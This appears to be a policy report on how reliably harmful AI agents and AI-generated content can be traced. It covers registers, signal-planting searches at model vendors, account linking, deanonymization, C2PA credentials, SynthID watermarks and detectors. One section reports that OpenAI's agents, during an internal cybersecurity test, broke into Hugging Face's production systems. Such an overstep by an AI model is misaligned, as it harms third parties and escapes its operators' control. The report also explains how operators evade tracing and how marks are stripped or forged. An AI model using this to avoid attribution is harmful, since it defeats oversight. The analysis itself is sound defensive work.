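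On a blockchain register such as ERC-8004, transferring an agent's token transfers ownership of the agent, so selling the token updates the register at once. If the seller hands over the private key instead, or sells the company that holds it, the register still shows the same address. A buyer could use this to take over an agent's good reputation without anyone noticing.

Drake's draft addresses a related problem, the reuse of old identifiers. When an internet domain name expires, it can pass to a stranger, who inherits the trust or blame attached to it. Drake's register would never reassign an identifier and would keep a history of the devices tied to it. An investigator could therefore establish which device an agent was using on the day of an incident, but would need another source for the name of its operator that day.

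### Agents that never register

A register covers only the agents that people enter in it. If operators register 90% of agents, and checks fail to identify 1% of those, the share that escapes identification is

10% + (90% × 1%) = 10.9%.

Almost all of this total comes from unregistered agents. Making the checks ten times as accurate would reduce it only to 10.09%, while raising registration to 99% would reduce it to just under 2%.

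The calculation assumes that offenders register as often as everyone else, which is unlikely if registration makes them easier to catch. The table shows how many offenders go undetected when fewer of them register and checks still miss 1% of the registered ones.

| Offenders that register | Offenders that escape identification |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 80.2% |
| 5% | 95.1% |

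Overall registration could stay close to 90% in every row because offenders are a small minority. A register's operators could therefore truthfully report high coverage while missing most of the agents people wanted to trace.

One response is to turn unregistered agents away. The AI AGENT Act would allow large platforms to do this, but it would not cover a small site like DseWiki. In 2024, Chan and colleagues instead recommended that services continue to admit AI systems without IDs, but suggested that companies handling financial transactions could limit how many requests such systems make.

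Refusing all unregistered agents would mostly affect honest operators. Suppose that 900,000 of a million agents are registered, and that the million include 1,000 offenders, only 200 of whom are registered. The 100,000 unregistered agents then include 800 offenders and 99,200 harmless agents, so a website that blocked all unregistered agents would turn away 124 harmless ones for each offender. A website might accept this, since the harmless ones could register and return. But if it suspected every unregistered agent of wrongdoing, it would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

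Blocking also requires the website to recognise that a visitor is an agent. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), one purpose of Estonia's code is to make clear whether a person or an agent has acted. But an agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user, and it has no reason to present a code unless its operator wants it to. If the account belongs to that user, the website identifies the right person and is wrong only about whether that person or an agent acted. If the account is stolen, the website identifies the wrong person, and finding the real operator depends on evidence that no register contains, such as the logs of the company that hosts the model.

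## Can an unregistered agent be traced to the account behind it?

An unregistered agent presents no identifier that a website could check. If it runs on a hosted model, tracing it means showing that an event in the victim's record and an entry in the vendor's log belong to the same session.

### How two investigations met at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The company detected the intrusion and used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model powered the agents. The company could not tell whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

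OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but did not realise it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, but nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account on an outside storage service. They warned Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hugging Face also learned of OpenAI's role only that week.

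The shared credentials were not conclusive, because some of the credentials the agents used were exposed on the public internet, where a second intruder could have found them. In its report, OpenAI treats the overlap only as a sign that the two incidents might be the same. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname of a server that OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. The storage account adds less than it seems to, because OpenAI had found the credentials inside it. The hostname is stronger evidence, since an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use OpenAI's server.

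The match depended on OpenAI noticing a problem and contacting Hugging Face. It was also simpler than most would be, because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator. If an OpenAI customer had run the agents, Hugging Face would have had to ask vendors to search their logs, with no obvious term to search for.

### Planting signals and searching for them

Chocron and colleagues propose planting that search term in the agent's conversation. If an agent is sending scam messages, for example, an authority such as a police force or a platform's abuse team takes over the victim's side of the conversation. It secretly draws k signals at random from a list of n and writes replies that contain them. It then sends the vendor the k signals, a narrow time window around when the agent read the replies, and a threshold m. The vendor checks every session active in that window and produces a ranked list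 of those with at least m of the k signals, along with their accounts.

Some agents do not accept messages, so the authority has to plant the signals where those agents are likely to go. The agents on DseWiki kept returning to the same pages, which would have made this easy. If an agent never reads the planted text, the search misses that agent but does not create a false match.

The simplest signal is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations. If each of 100,000 sessions contained a random code of this form, the expected number that would match a given code by chance is about 0.00005. In their tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every string that reached the model, but some strings never reached it because many agents strip or summarise a web page before passing it on. When a language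 model extracted the page's content first, the visible strings shown in the paper still reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

An exact match shows only that a session read the marked text. If the authority plants the string on a public page, a stranger who asks a chatbot to summarise that page will match too. Anyone who discovers the string could also forge an attribution by feeding it to another party's agent. Strings in a private conversation are safer because only one agent should receive them.

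Strings are also unreliable when operators try to evade the search. The researchers then use signals that depend on meaning, such as a caller's anger or the purpose of a web page, which a detector at the vendor has to recognise. Each signal is common on its own, so the search relies on the combination.

### How often the search is right

The researchers tested such signals on web pages, conversations and cyber tasks, in which an agent tried to break into practice websites. The table shows how often the search recovered sessions that contained the planted signals and how often it wrongly matched sessions that did not.

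| Content | Signals required | Marked sessions recovered | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Cyber tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Cyber tasks | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The last column is a false match rate, as this report uses the term. For web pages, lowering that rate from 10.6% to 0.23% raised the share of marked pages missed from 3% to 23%.

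The three sets of figures are not equally reliable. The false match rate for web pages comes from about 200,000 real pages. The rate for conversations comes from 180,000 synthetic conversations, which a small language model wrote around 41 everyday scenarios, so real customers' sessions could produce more false matches or fewer. The 3.6% rate for cyber tasks comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 8%. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the cyber detector's sensitivity after seeing results from the same sessions.

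The search may look better than it is because the marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones. The researchers did not run a comparison with equal lengths, so part of the measured recovery may come from the detector having more text to work with. Long unmarked sessions might also match more often than the short ones in the test.

Deliberate evasion made little difference for web pages and a great deal for conversations. These are the recovery rates with five signals and the looser thresholds:

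| Content | No evasion | Operator does not know the list of possible signals | Operator knows the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Cyber tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The drop to 19.2% is a serious weakness because scams and harassment happen in conversations, and their operators have good reason to hide. Planting more signals helps. With nine signals and a threshold of four, the search recovered 99.4% of marked conversations when the operator didn't try to evade it and 47% when the operator knew the list.

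Evasion also cut the agent's success rate on the cyber tasks, from 39% to 17% when tested with six signals and from 31% to 9% when tested separately with seven. An operator who wanted to rule out any match at the strictest settings also had to give up 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of ordinary web pages or 42.7% of ordinary cyber sessions. A scammer with many potential victims might accept these losses, but someone attacking one particular company probably could not.

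The tests also leave out agents that run on their operators' own machines, so the search would find a smaller share of all harmful agents than these figures suggest.

### From one true session to 230 false candidates

Suppose that 100,000 sessions are active in the time window and one of them belongs to the agent. At the strictest setting for web pages, the expected number of false candidates is

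100,000 × 0.0023 = 230.

The N × f rule applies here too, with sessions in place of register entries. The list includes the true session 76.7% of the time, and about one candidate in 300 is correct. The loosest setting would produce 10,600 false candidates.

Staff at the vendor can shorten the list by reading what the model wrote in each logged session and ruling out unrelated ones, such as help with a tax return when the victim received a romance scam. But for each request, employees would look through the private sessions of about 230 uninvolved customers. Halving the time window would halve that number, provided the authority knows precisely when the agent read the text.

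If the authority does not know which vendor hosts the model, it has to ask several, and each adds false candidates. Five vendors with 100,000 sessions each would return about 1,150 candidates in total. If the agent runs on its operator's own machine, every candidate is false.

A second round would help much more. The authority plants a fresh set of signals, and the vendor keeps only the candidates that match both times. If the rounds are independent, the false match rates multiply, and so do the recovery rates:

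| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 6 of 7: false candidates | 230 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Web pages, 6 of 7: chance the true one remains | 77% | 59% | 45% |
| Conversations, 3 of 5: false candidates | 1,500 | 22.5 | 0.3 |
| Conversations, 3 of 5: chance the true one remains | 96% | 93% | 90% |

Three rounds at the loose setting for conversations leave fewer false candidates than two rounds at the strict setting for web pages, and they exclude the true session far less often. An authority that can keep a conversation going should therefore use several loose rounds rather than a few strict ones.

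All of this assumes that the rounds are independent, which is doubtful. The cyber results show that signals tend to occur together. The detector found an average of 6.3 of the 28 signals (22.5%) in an unmarked session. If the signals were independent, an unmarked session would contain all seven of a chosen set about 0.003% of the time. The measured rate was 1.8%, about 600 times higher. Some sessions evidently trigger many signals at once, and they are likely to do so again in the next round.

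The effect on the second round can be large. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions come from customers whose agents read pages that produce a false match 23% of the time, and the other sessions never match. The first round still returns 230 false candidates. If the same customers are active in the second round, about 53 of those candidates match again, instead of the 0.5 expected if every session were equally likely to match.

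Large customers are also hard to rule out. An agent may start a new session between rounds, in which case the vendor has to compare accounts instead of sessions. Even at a false match rate of 0.23%, an account with 1,000 sessions in the window has about a 90% chance of at least one false match in each round, so the biggest customers would remain possible matches round after round. Vendors could correct for this by counting how many of an account's sessions match, but that would also hide a single harmful agent inside a big company's account.

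### Linking accounts that share an operator

Once a vendor has found one of an operator's accounts, it can look for the others through shared payment cards, network addresses, devices and patterns of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes large-scale tracing of accounts used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 the company attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together had more than 16 million exchanges, to three Chinese AI developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It made the attributions "with high confidence", mainly from network addresses, information attached to requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies that had seen the same activity supported some of the attributions.

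The evidence differed by developer. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers there. For Moonshot, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's published product plans, and nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This switch is the weakest evidence, because plenty of legitimate customers also move quickly to a new model.

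Anthropic gives no error rate for any of these three attributions. Each could be right about the company behind the campaign and still include unrelated accounts. An error rate of 1% across the 24,000 accounts would mean that 240 were wrongly linked to a campaign. Strong evidence about a few accounts, such as a match with a named employee, does not show that the thousands of others investigators added through weaker links were part of the same campaign.

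Resellers make such mistakes more likely. The developers reached Claude through proxy services. One of these services managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. As with any chain of deployers, a payment card shared by these accounts would identify the reseller but not the customer who sent a request.

Errors can also spread from one account to the next. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a network address with C, a vendor may put all three in one group. Suppose the vendor has correctly grouped 100 accounts belonging to one operator and 200 belonging to another. A single false link between the groups merges them and creates 100 × 200 = 20,000 false pairs. This is a reason to require more than one shared clue before joining two large groups.

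More recent reports cover other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, attributes two groups of banned accounts to operators in Russia and Iran. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which it describes as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Investigators probably give such cases more attention than routine bans, so even if every published attribution were right, we would learn little about how often everyday account linking goes wrong.

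A vendor could measure this itself by taking accounts it knows belong to one customer, hiding the payment details, and checking whether the remaining information identifies the right customer. Academic researchers have built similar tests using accounts whose owners they already knew.

### Matching accounts by what people write

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, linked accounts using text alone. They started with 987 LinkedIn profiles that their owners had linked to from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match each profile to the right account among about 89,000 candidates. One language model summarised what each person had revealed about themselves, a search picked the 100 most similar candidates, and other models chose among these and stated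 how confident they were. The method could decline to answer.

The researchers set the required confidence so that 90% of the declared matches were right, which means a false discovery rate of 10%. The share of true matches found then depended on the number of candidates:

| Candidate accounts | True matches found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | about 45% |
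| 100 million (extrapolated) | about 27% |

Recall falls by only 13 points while the pool grows 89-fold. At a false discovery rate of 1%, the method found 45.1% of the matches in the main experiment, while an older method without language models found 0.1%. But the last two rows extend the trend far beyond the data. Lermen and colleagues describe a similar projection for Reddit as coarse; it puts recall at about 35% with a million candidates.

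How much a person has written matters more than the size of the pool. In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialised ones, and tried to match the halves using only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A new account with few posts would therefore be hard to link to an old one.

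These tests assume that everyone has a match to find. A vendor that looks for the new accounts of banned customers cannot assume this, since many of them never return. The earlier precision formula then applies, with p as the share of people who have a second account in the pool, s as the share of these whom the method matches correctly, and q as the share of the others for whom it still declares a match. It needs one extra term, w, for the share of people with a second account whom the method matches to somebody else:

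p × s / (p × s + p × w + (1 − p) × q).

Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, their method can find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Their test was too small to support this. With p at 0.0001 and s at 0.09, 90% precision requires a false match rate, q, of no more than about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 people without a match, so the claim rests on seeing no false matches among them. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, which would reduce precision to 1.5%.

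The people in the tests were probably easier to match than someone who is hiding. Those who link their forum account to LinkedIn evidently don't mind being identified, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that a person keeps apart. The researchers accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for other people, because nothing about an average profile should make a cautious method guess wrongly more often. That is plausible for ordinary users, but nobody in the tests was trying to write like somebody else.

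### Naming an author from a single text

The newest models can sometimes name an author without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

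The model's stated confidence helped indicate which answers were right. It gave a confidence of at least 25% on a quarter of the recent public texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Across 1,000 of these recent texts, that is about 218 correct names and 32 wrong ones. Of all answers, 0.3% were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. That rate is low for a single investigation, but a platform that checked a million comments could expect about 3,000 such errors, each naming the wrong person.

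The results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it had rated as unknown. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified 79% of comments in a forum about the C++ programming language but 13% in one about anthropology. Most operators of harmful agents are not published authors, so a model would usually fail to name them. If it offers a name anyway, it will tend to mistakenly name someone who writes a lot online.

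Neither study tested the prompts people type into an AI system, which are the text a vendor would have to compare. A long set of instructions in an operator's own words might be about as useful for identifying its author as a forum post. Short commands and pasted documents would probably be much less useful.

Writing style is of little use to the victim, who sees only what the agent wrote. The operator's own writing is in the prompts, which only the vendor has. In Desai and colleagues' study of public peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated, the models named the right reviewer only 1% to 4% of the time. A real person had submitted each of these reviews under their own name, yet little of that person's style was left in the text.

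## How reliably can content be traced to the AI system that made it?

An AI-written text can contain good evidence of the system that produced it, even if it contains few clues to the person behind it. The connection between the text and the system is the first of the four links from an action to a party. A company can attach a signed record to each file its system makes, and it can also hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the content itself. If it does neither, others can run software that looks for a style typical of AI. A false match here means attributing content to an AI system that did not make it, and a false non-match means failing to attribute content to the system that made it.

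### Signed records attached to files

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and the camera makers Sony and Nikon, according to The Washington Post. C2PA calls each record a manifest, or Content Credential. A manifest can identify the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it.

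A cryptographic hash ties the manifest to the file:

1. The AI company's software calculates the hash, a number that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. The calculation leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest.
2. The software writes the hash into the manifest, next to the statements about the file's origin.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's private key.
4. A viewer's software later checks the signature, recalculates the hash and compares the two values.

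If someone edits the picture or moves the manifest to a different picture, the two hashes differ and the check fails. Accidental false matches are about as unlikely as two registered agents generating the same key.

Misses are much more common, because a file can easily lose its manifest. A screenshot is a new file without one, and many programs discard the manifest when they save or convert a picture. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's image watermark, notes that people often strip metadata by accident and can remove it on purpose with no effort.

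C2PA's standard includes a way to recover a lost manifest. The publisher keeps a copy of the manifest in an online registry, and either hides a watermark containing a reference number in the picture or stores a fingerprint, which is a compact description of how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint changes little when someone crops or compresses the picture. Anyone who finds a copy of the picture without its manifest can then use the number or the fingerprint to look up the manifest.

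A fingerprint lookup, like any search of many records, returns more false matches as the registry grows. imgkey, an anonymous website about C2PA, puts the false match rate of widely used fingerprinting schemes at around one in a million. At that rate, each lookup in a registry of 100 million pictures would return about 100 false matches. A reference number avoids this because it points to a single entry. With either method, the hash in the recovered manifest will not match the altered copy, so someone still has to compare the copy with the original.

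### How often social media platforms label AI content

A picture's manifest helps ordinary users only if the platform showing the picture reads the manifest. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a notice that was hard to find, and most of the platforms stripped or ignored the metadata, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*.

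Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test in March 2026. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025.

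Some of these misses began before the upload. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Results were much better when the generator attached them. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

These audits counted visible labels, so they don't show how often platforms keep the metadata itself. A platform could preserve a manifest without displaying it, or it could read the manifest, add its own label and then discard the manifest. That label would satisfy most viewers, but an investigator who downloaded the picture would have no signature to check.

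### A valid signature on a misleading picture

A successful check of a file's Content Credentials proves that the holder of a particular key signed the manifest and that nobody has changed the file since. C2PA (2025) stresses that it does not establish whether the file's stated history is true.

Someone could display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its images. The manifest would correctly record that the camera took the photograph, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the scene was real. Conversely, a politician embarrassed by a genuine photograph could have an AI tool process it and circulate the new version with the tool's credential attached. Anthropic's credentials, for example, record that a file was "made or processed" with its AI model, Claude. A viewer who reads that as "made" would dismiss a real photograph as fake.

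Neither trick requires a stolen key or a failed check. The best protection is a manifest that records what the tool did, such as removing an object, and the EU's code of practice encourages AI companies to include these details. Even then, viewers have to decide whether they trust the signer. C2PA notes that a file with gaps in its history can still be trusted based on who signed the latest credential, so a careless signer could make a misleading file seem trustworthy.

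### How SynthID marks text

Plain text cannot carry metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so a mark has to be in the words. Google DeepMind's SynthID family of watermarks includes one for text, published in 2024. Anthropic uses a version of the text watermark for Claude (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026).

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. SynthID replaces the ordinary random draw with one that somebody holding a secret key can check. A simplified version works like this:

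1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to give every possible next token a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin.
2. It draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities.
3. It keeps the candidate with the 1, or picks either if they are tied.

The full method compares more candidates in a knockout tournament, with new coin tosses in each round. The tosses favour different words in different contexts, so the method does not generally favour "grey" over "overcast".

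To test a text, the detector uses the key to recreate the toss for each token and counts the 1s. In a human text, or one from an AI system with a different key, about half of the tokens should have a 1. In a marked text there should be more. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only when both do. If both draws produce the same token, the chance is only one in two. With c as the chance that the two draws coincide, the expected share of 1s is

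1/2 + (1 − c)/4.

The formula shows why some texts are hard to watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", almost every draw will be "Mathematica", so c is close to 1 and the word adds no evidence. Anthropic gives this example and notes that computer code also carries less of a watermark than ordinary prose, because it often has to be exact.

### Choosing the threshold

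The detector needs a cut-off for how many 1s count as a match. Since the tosses in an unmarked text behave like those of a fair coin, whoever runs the detector can calculate how often a given count will come up by chance. For instance, fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts of 200 tokens will have 127 or more 1s.

The table uses the simplified method and assumes that the two draws coincide half the time, so on average 62.5% of tokens in a marked text have a 1. Each cut-off is the lowest that keeps the false match rate at or below one in 10,000.

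| Length in tokens | 1s needed for a match | Marked texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 89% |
| 200 | 127 | 58% |
| 400 | 238 | 10% |
| 800 | 454 | 0.04% |

The real SynthID gets more evidence from each token because its tournament has many rounds, so it should miss fewer texts at any length. Longer texts are easier to detect with either version. Reducing the false match rate to one in a million would raise the cut-off for 400 tokens to 248 and the share of marked texts missed from 10% to about 40%.

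The same phrase always produces the same tosses, so a song that repeats one line 50 times does not provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. A detector that counted each repetition separately would wrongly flag some human texts much more often than the formula predicts.

Editing weakens the mark more than one might expect, because each toss also depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the software uses the previous four tokens and an editor replaces one token in ten at random. A toss survives only if its own token and the four before it are all unchanged, which happens

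0.9^5 ≈ 59%

of the time. In the simplified method, the miss rate for 800 tokens then rises from 0.04% to about 35%, and for 400 tokens from 10% to about 79%. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark in place, while a rewrite that replaces every word removes it.

A customer's settings can also cause misses. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not reliably mark text if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. With no randomness at all, the watermark would have no random choices to influence.

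### How 10,000 wrong labels become nearly a million

Even a strict threshold produces many errors on a large platform. Suppose a platform checks 100 million human-made items a day with a false match rate of one in 10,000. It will wrongly label

100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000

of them every day.

That result is for one detector. Each AI company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model, and a platform that wants to catch everything has to run many tests on each item. The European Commission counts 95 organisations that have signed the marking section of the EU's code. If each had its own watermark, and the platform ran 95 detectors with independent errors, about 0.95% of human-made items would match at least one, and the platform would wrongly label about 945,000 items a day. The real number of detectors should be lower because some signatories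 will share one and others don't run AI systems.

The code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One permitted method is a "signpost", a publicly readable signal in the content that indicates which detector to use. Most human-made items would have no signpost, so a platform could skip the watermark tests on them, which would reduce both false matches and computation. But a signal that anyone can read is probably easier to remove than a secret one.

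### Watermarks in pictures

*SynthID-Image* describes a watermark that Google adds after a picture is finished, so the same watermark works with any image generator. One program, the encoder, makes tiny changes to the picture, and another, the decoder, looks for them later.

A decoder of this kind may have no coin-toss formula, so the company may have to measure the false match rate on unmarked pictures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs to test about 30,000 of them with no false matches. The sample also has to resemble what people upload, because a decoder tested only on holiday photographs might make more mistakes on cartoons or scanned documents.

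*SynthID-Image* treats deciding what counts as a positive, and when the detector should abstain, as problems to solve before deployment. Abstaining serves the same purpose as the review band in record linkage.

The companies' own descriptions are less clear about how well marks survive deliberate attack. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six and fooled all but one. Someone determined to avoid detection can more easily use a system that adds no mark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the software that picks each word, and can leave the watermark out.

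### Genuine marks on human work

Even when a detector correctly identifies a watermark, the result can mislead people about who wrote the text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), a press office that drafts a release itself and uses Claude only to tidy up, translate or format it could produce a document that carries an AI mark.

How likely Claude's watermark is to be detected depends on the task. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so it carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and there may be too few changes for the watermark to be detected. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

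None of these cases is strictly a false match, because Claude did produce the marked words. But a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it could face the same accusation as one who had Claude write the whole thing. A tighter threshold would not help the first student. The teacher needs other evidence, such as the Spanish draft.

### Forged marks

Forged attribution is a more serious problem. Someone might copy a company's mark onto content its system did not make, or change the meaning of marked content while leaving the mark intact. The forger could then blame the company for a defamatory text, or persuade people that a genuine recording is AI-generated.

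Making a watermark hard to remove can make the second kind of forgery easier. A mark that survives light editing also survives when somebody adds "not" to a key sentence. The detector would still find the mark, although the system never made that claim. Signed metadata does not have this weakness, because any change to the file alters its hash. An intact signature shows that the company's system signed exactly this file, while a watermark alone shows only that some of the content probably came from the system.

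The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires companies to test their marks against copying, removal and modification, and to measure how well they detect tampering. It encourages them to limit how often one user can query a detector, since a forger with unlimited attempts could keep adjusting a text until the detector gave the desired result. Companies may also restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts. Anthropic currently restricts its text detector mainly to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, but anyone can use its checker for signed files.

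This restriction makes forgery harder, but it also makes it harder for an accused person to respond. A freelance writer whose client claims to have found a watermark may be unable to repeat the test. The code partly addresses this by requiring companies to provide, on request, a signed copy of a detection result with a hash of the content and the time of the test. The writer could at least ask the client for that copy and confirm that the test took place and was run on the right text.

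An AI company could settle some disputes by keeping a record of its system's outputs and searching it for the disputed text. The code allows such logging as an extra measure but not as a substitute for marks. An exact match in the log would be much stronger evidence than a watermark. If the log has no match, however, the company may have deleted the entry, or the user may have edited the text. Logs can also lead to the customer behind a text, whereas Claude's watermark contains no information about users.

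### Detectors that need no mark

Some detectors look for the style of AI-generated content instead of a mark. GPTZero measures how predictable a text's words are and how much that predictability varies, while Pangram is a neural network trained to separate human from AI writing. These detectors can examine text from open-weight models and from companies that add no watermark. But they typically report only that a text is AI-generated, so even a correct result may not identify the system that wrote it.

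Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of three detectors that were available in June 2026. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, which 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before ChatGPT's release. Three leading AI models wrote 297 passages from simple prompts and another 297 in imitation of those authors.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Simple AI passages missed | AI imitations missed |
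|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of writing. Fiction accounted for 16 of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged. All three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing, and Pangram missed 48% of those written by Google's Gemini. Epoch AI did not test other forms of evasion, such as paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, so the detectors may miss more text from people who make a serious effort to hide their use of AI.

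Zero false matches out of 495 is also compatible with an actual false match rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a platform that checks 100 million human-made items a day would wrongly label about 600,000 of them. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this, because each author contributed five passages, which are likely to resemble one another.

### Writers who learned English later

Epoch AI did not test non-native writers, who have had the most trouble with these detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they flagged few essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors relied heavily on predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing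 in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

The 61% figure is a poor guide to detectors in 2026 because they are different products. Copyleaks' *AI Detector Accuracy for Non-Native English Content* reports a false match rate below 1% for the company's own detector on texts by non-native English writers, though the company has an interest in the result. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes a study of 160 genuine student assignments in which none was wrongly flagged. It concludes that the false match rate varies widely with the tool, the sample and the settings, and is still highest for students who learned English later.

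There is also reason to expect some of the gap to persist. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) argues that second-language academic prose has recurrent features that make it predictable, and many detectors treat predictability as a sign of AI. A detector trained on more such prose might distinguish it from AI text. A university could check its own detector by running it on essays that its international students wrote before 2022 and counting the flags.

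The experts who drafted the EU's code judged that detectors that work without marks were not mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, and made them an optional addition to marking.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and China all have laws on marking AI content. None of the three sets a maximum error rate.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date. An amendment that entered into force six days earlier gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). A&O Shearman (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744. That grace period has now ended, and providers that fail to comply can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of their worldwide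 turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The law exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input, according to Paul, Weiss.

The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. It generally calls for two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and very short text needs none. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and the drafters discussed it with major AI companies.

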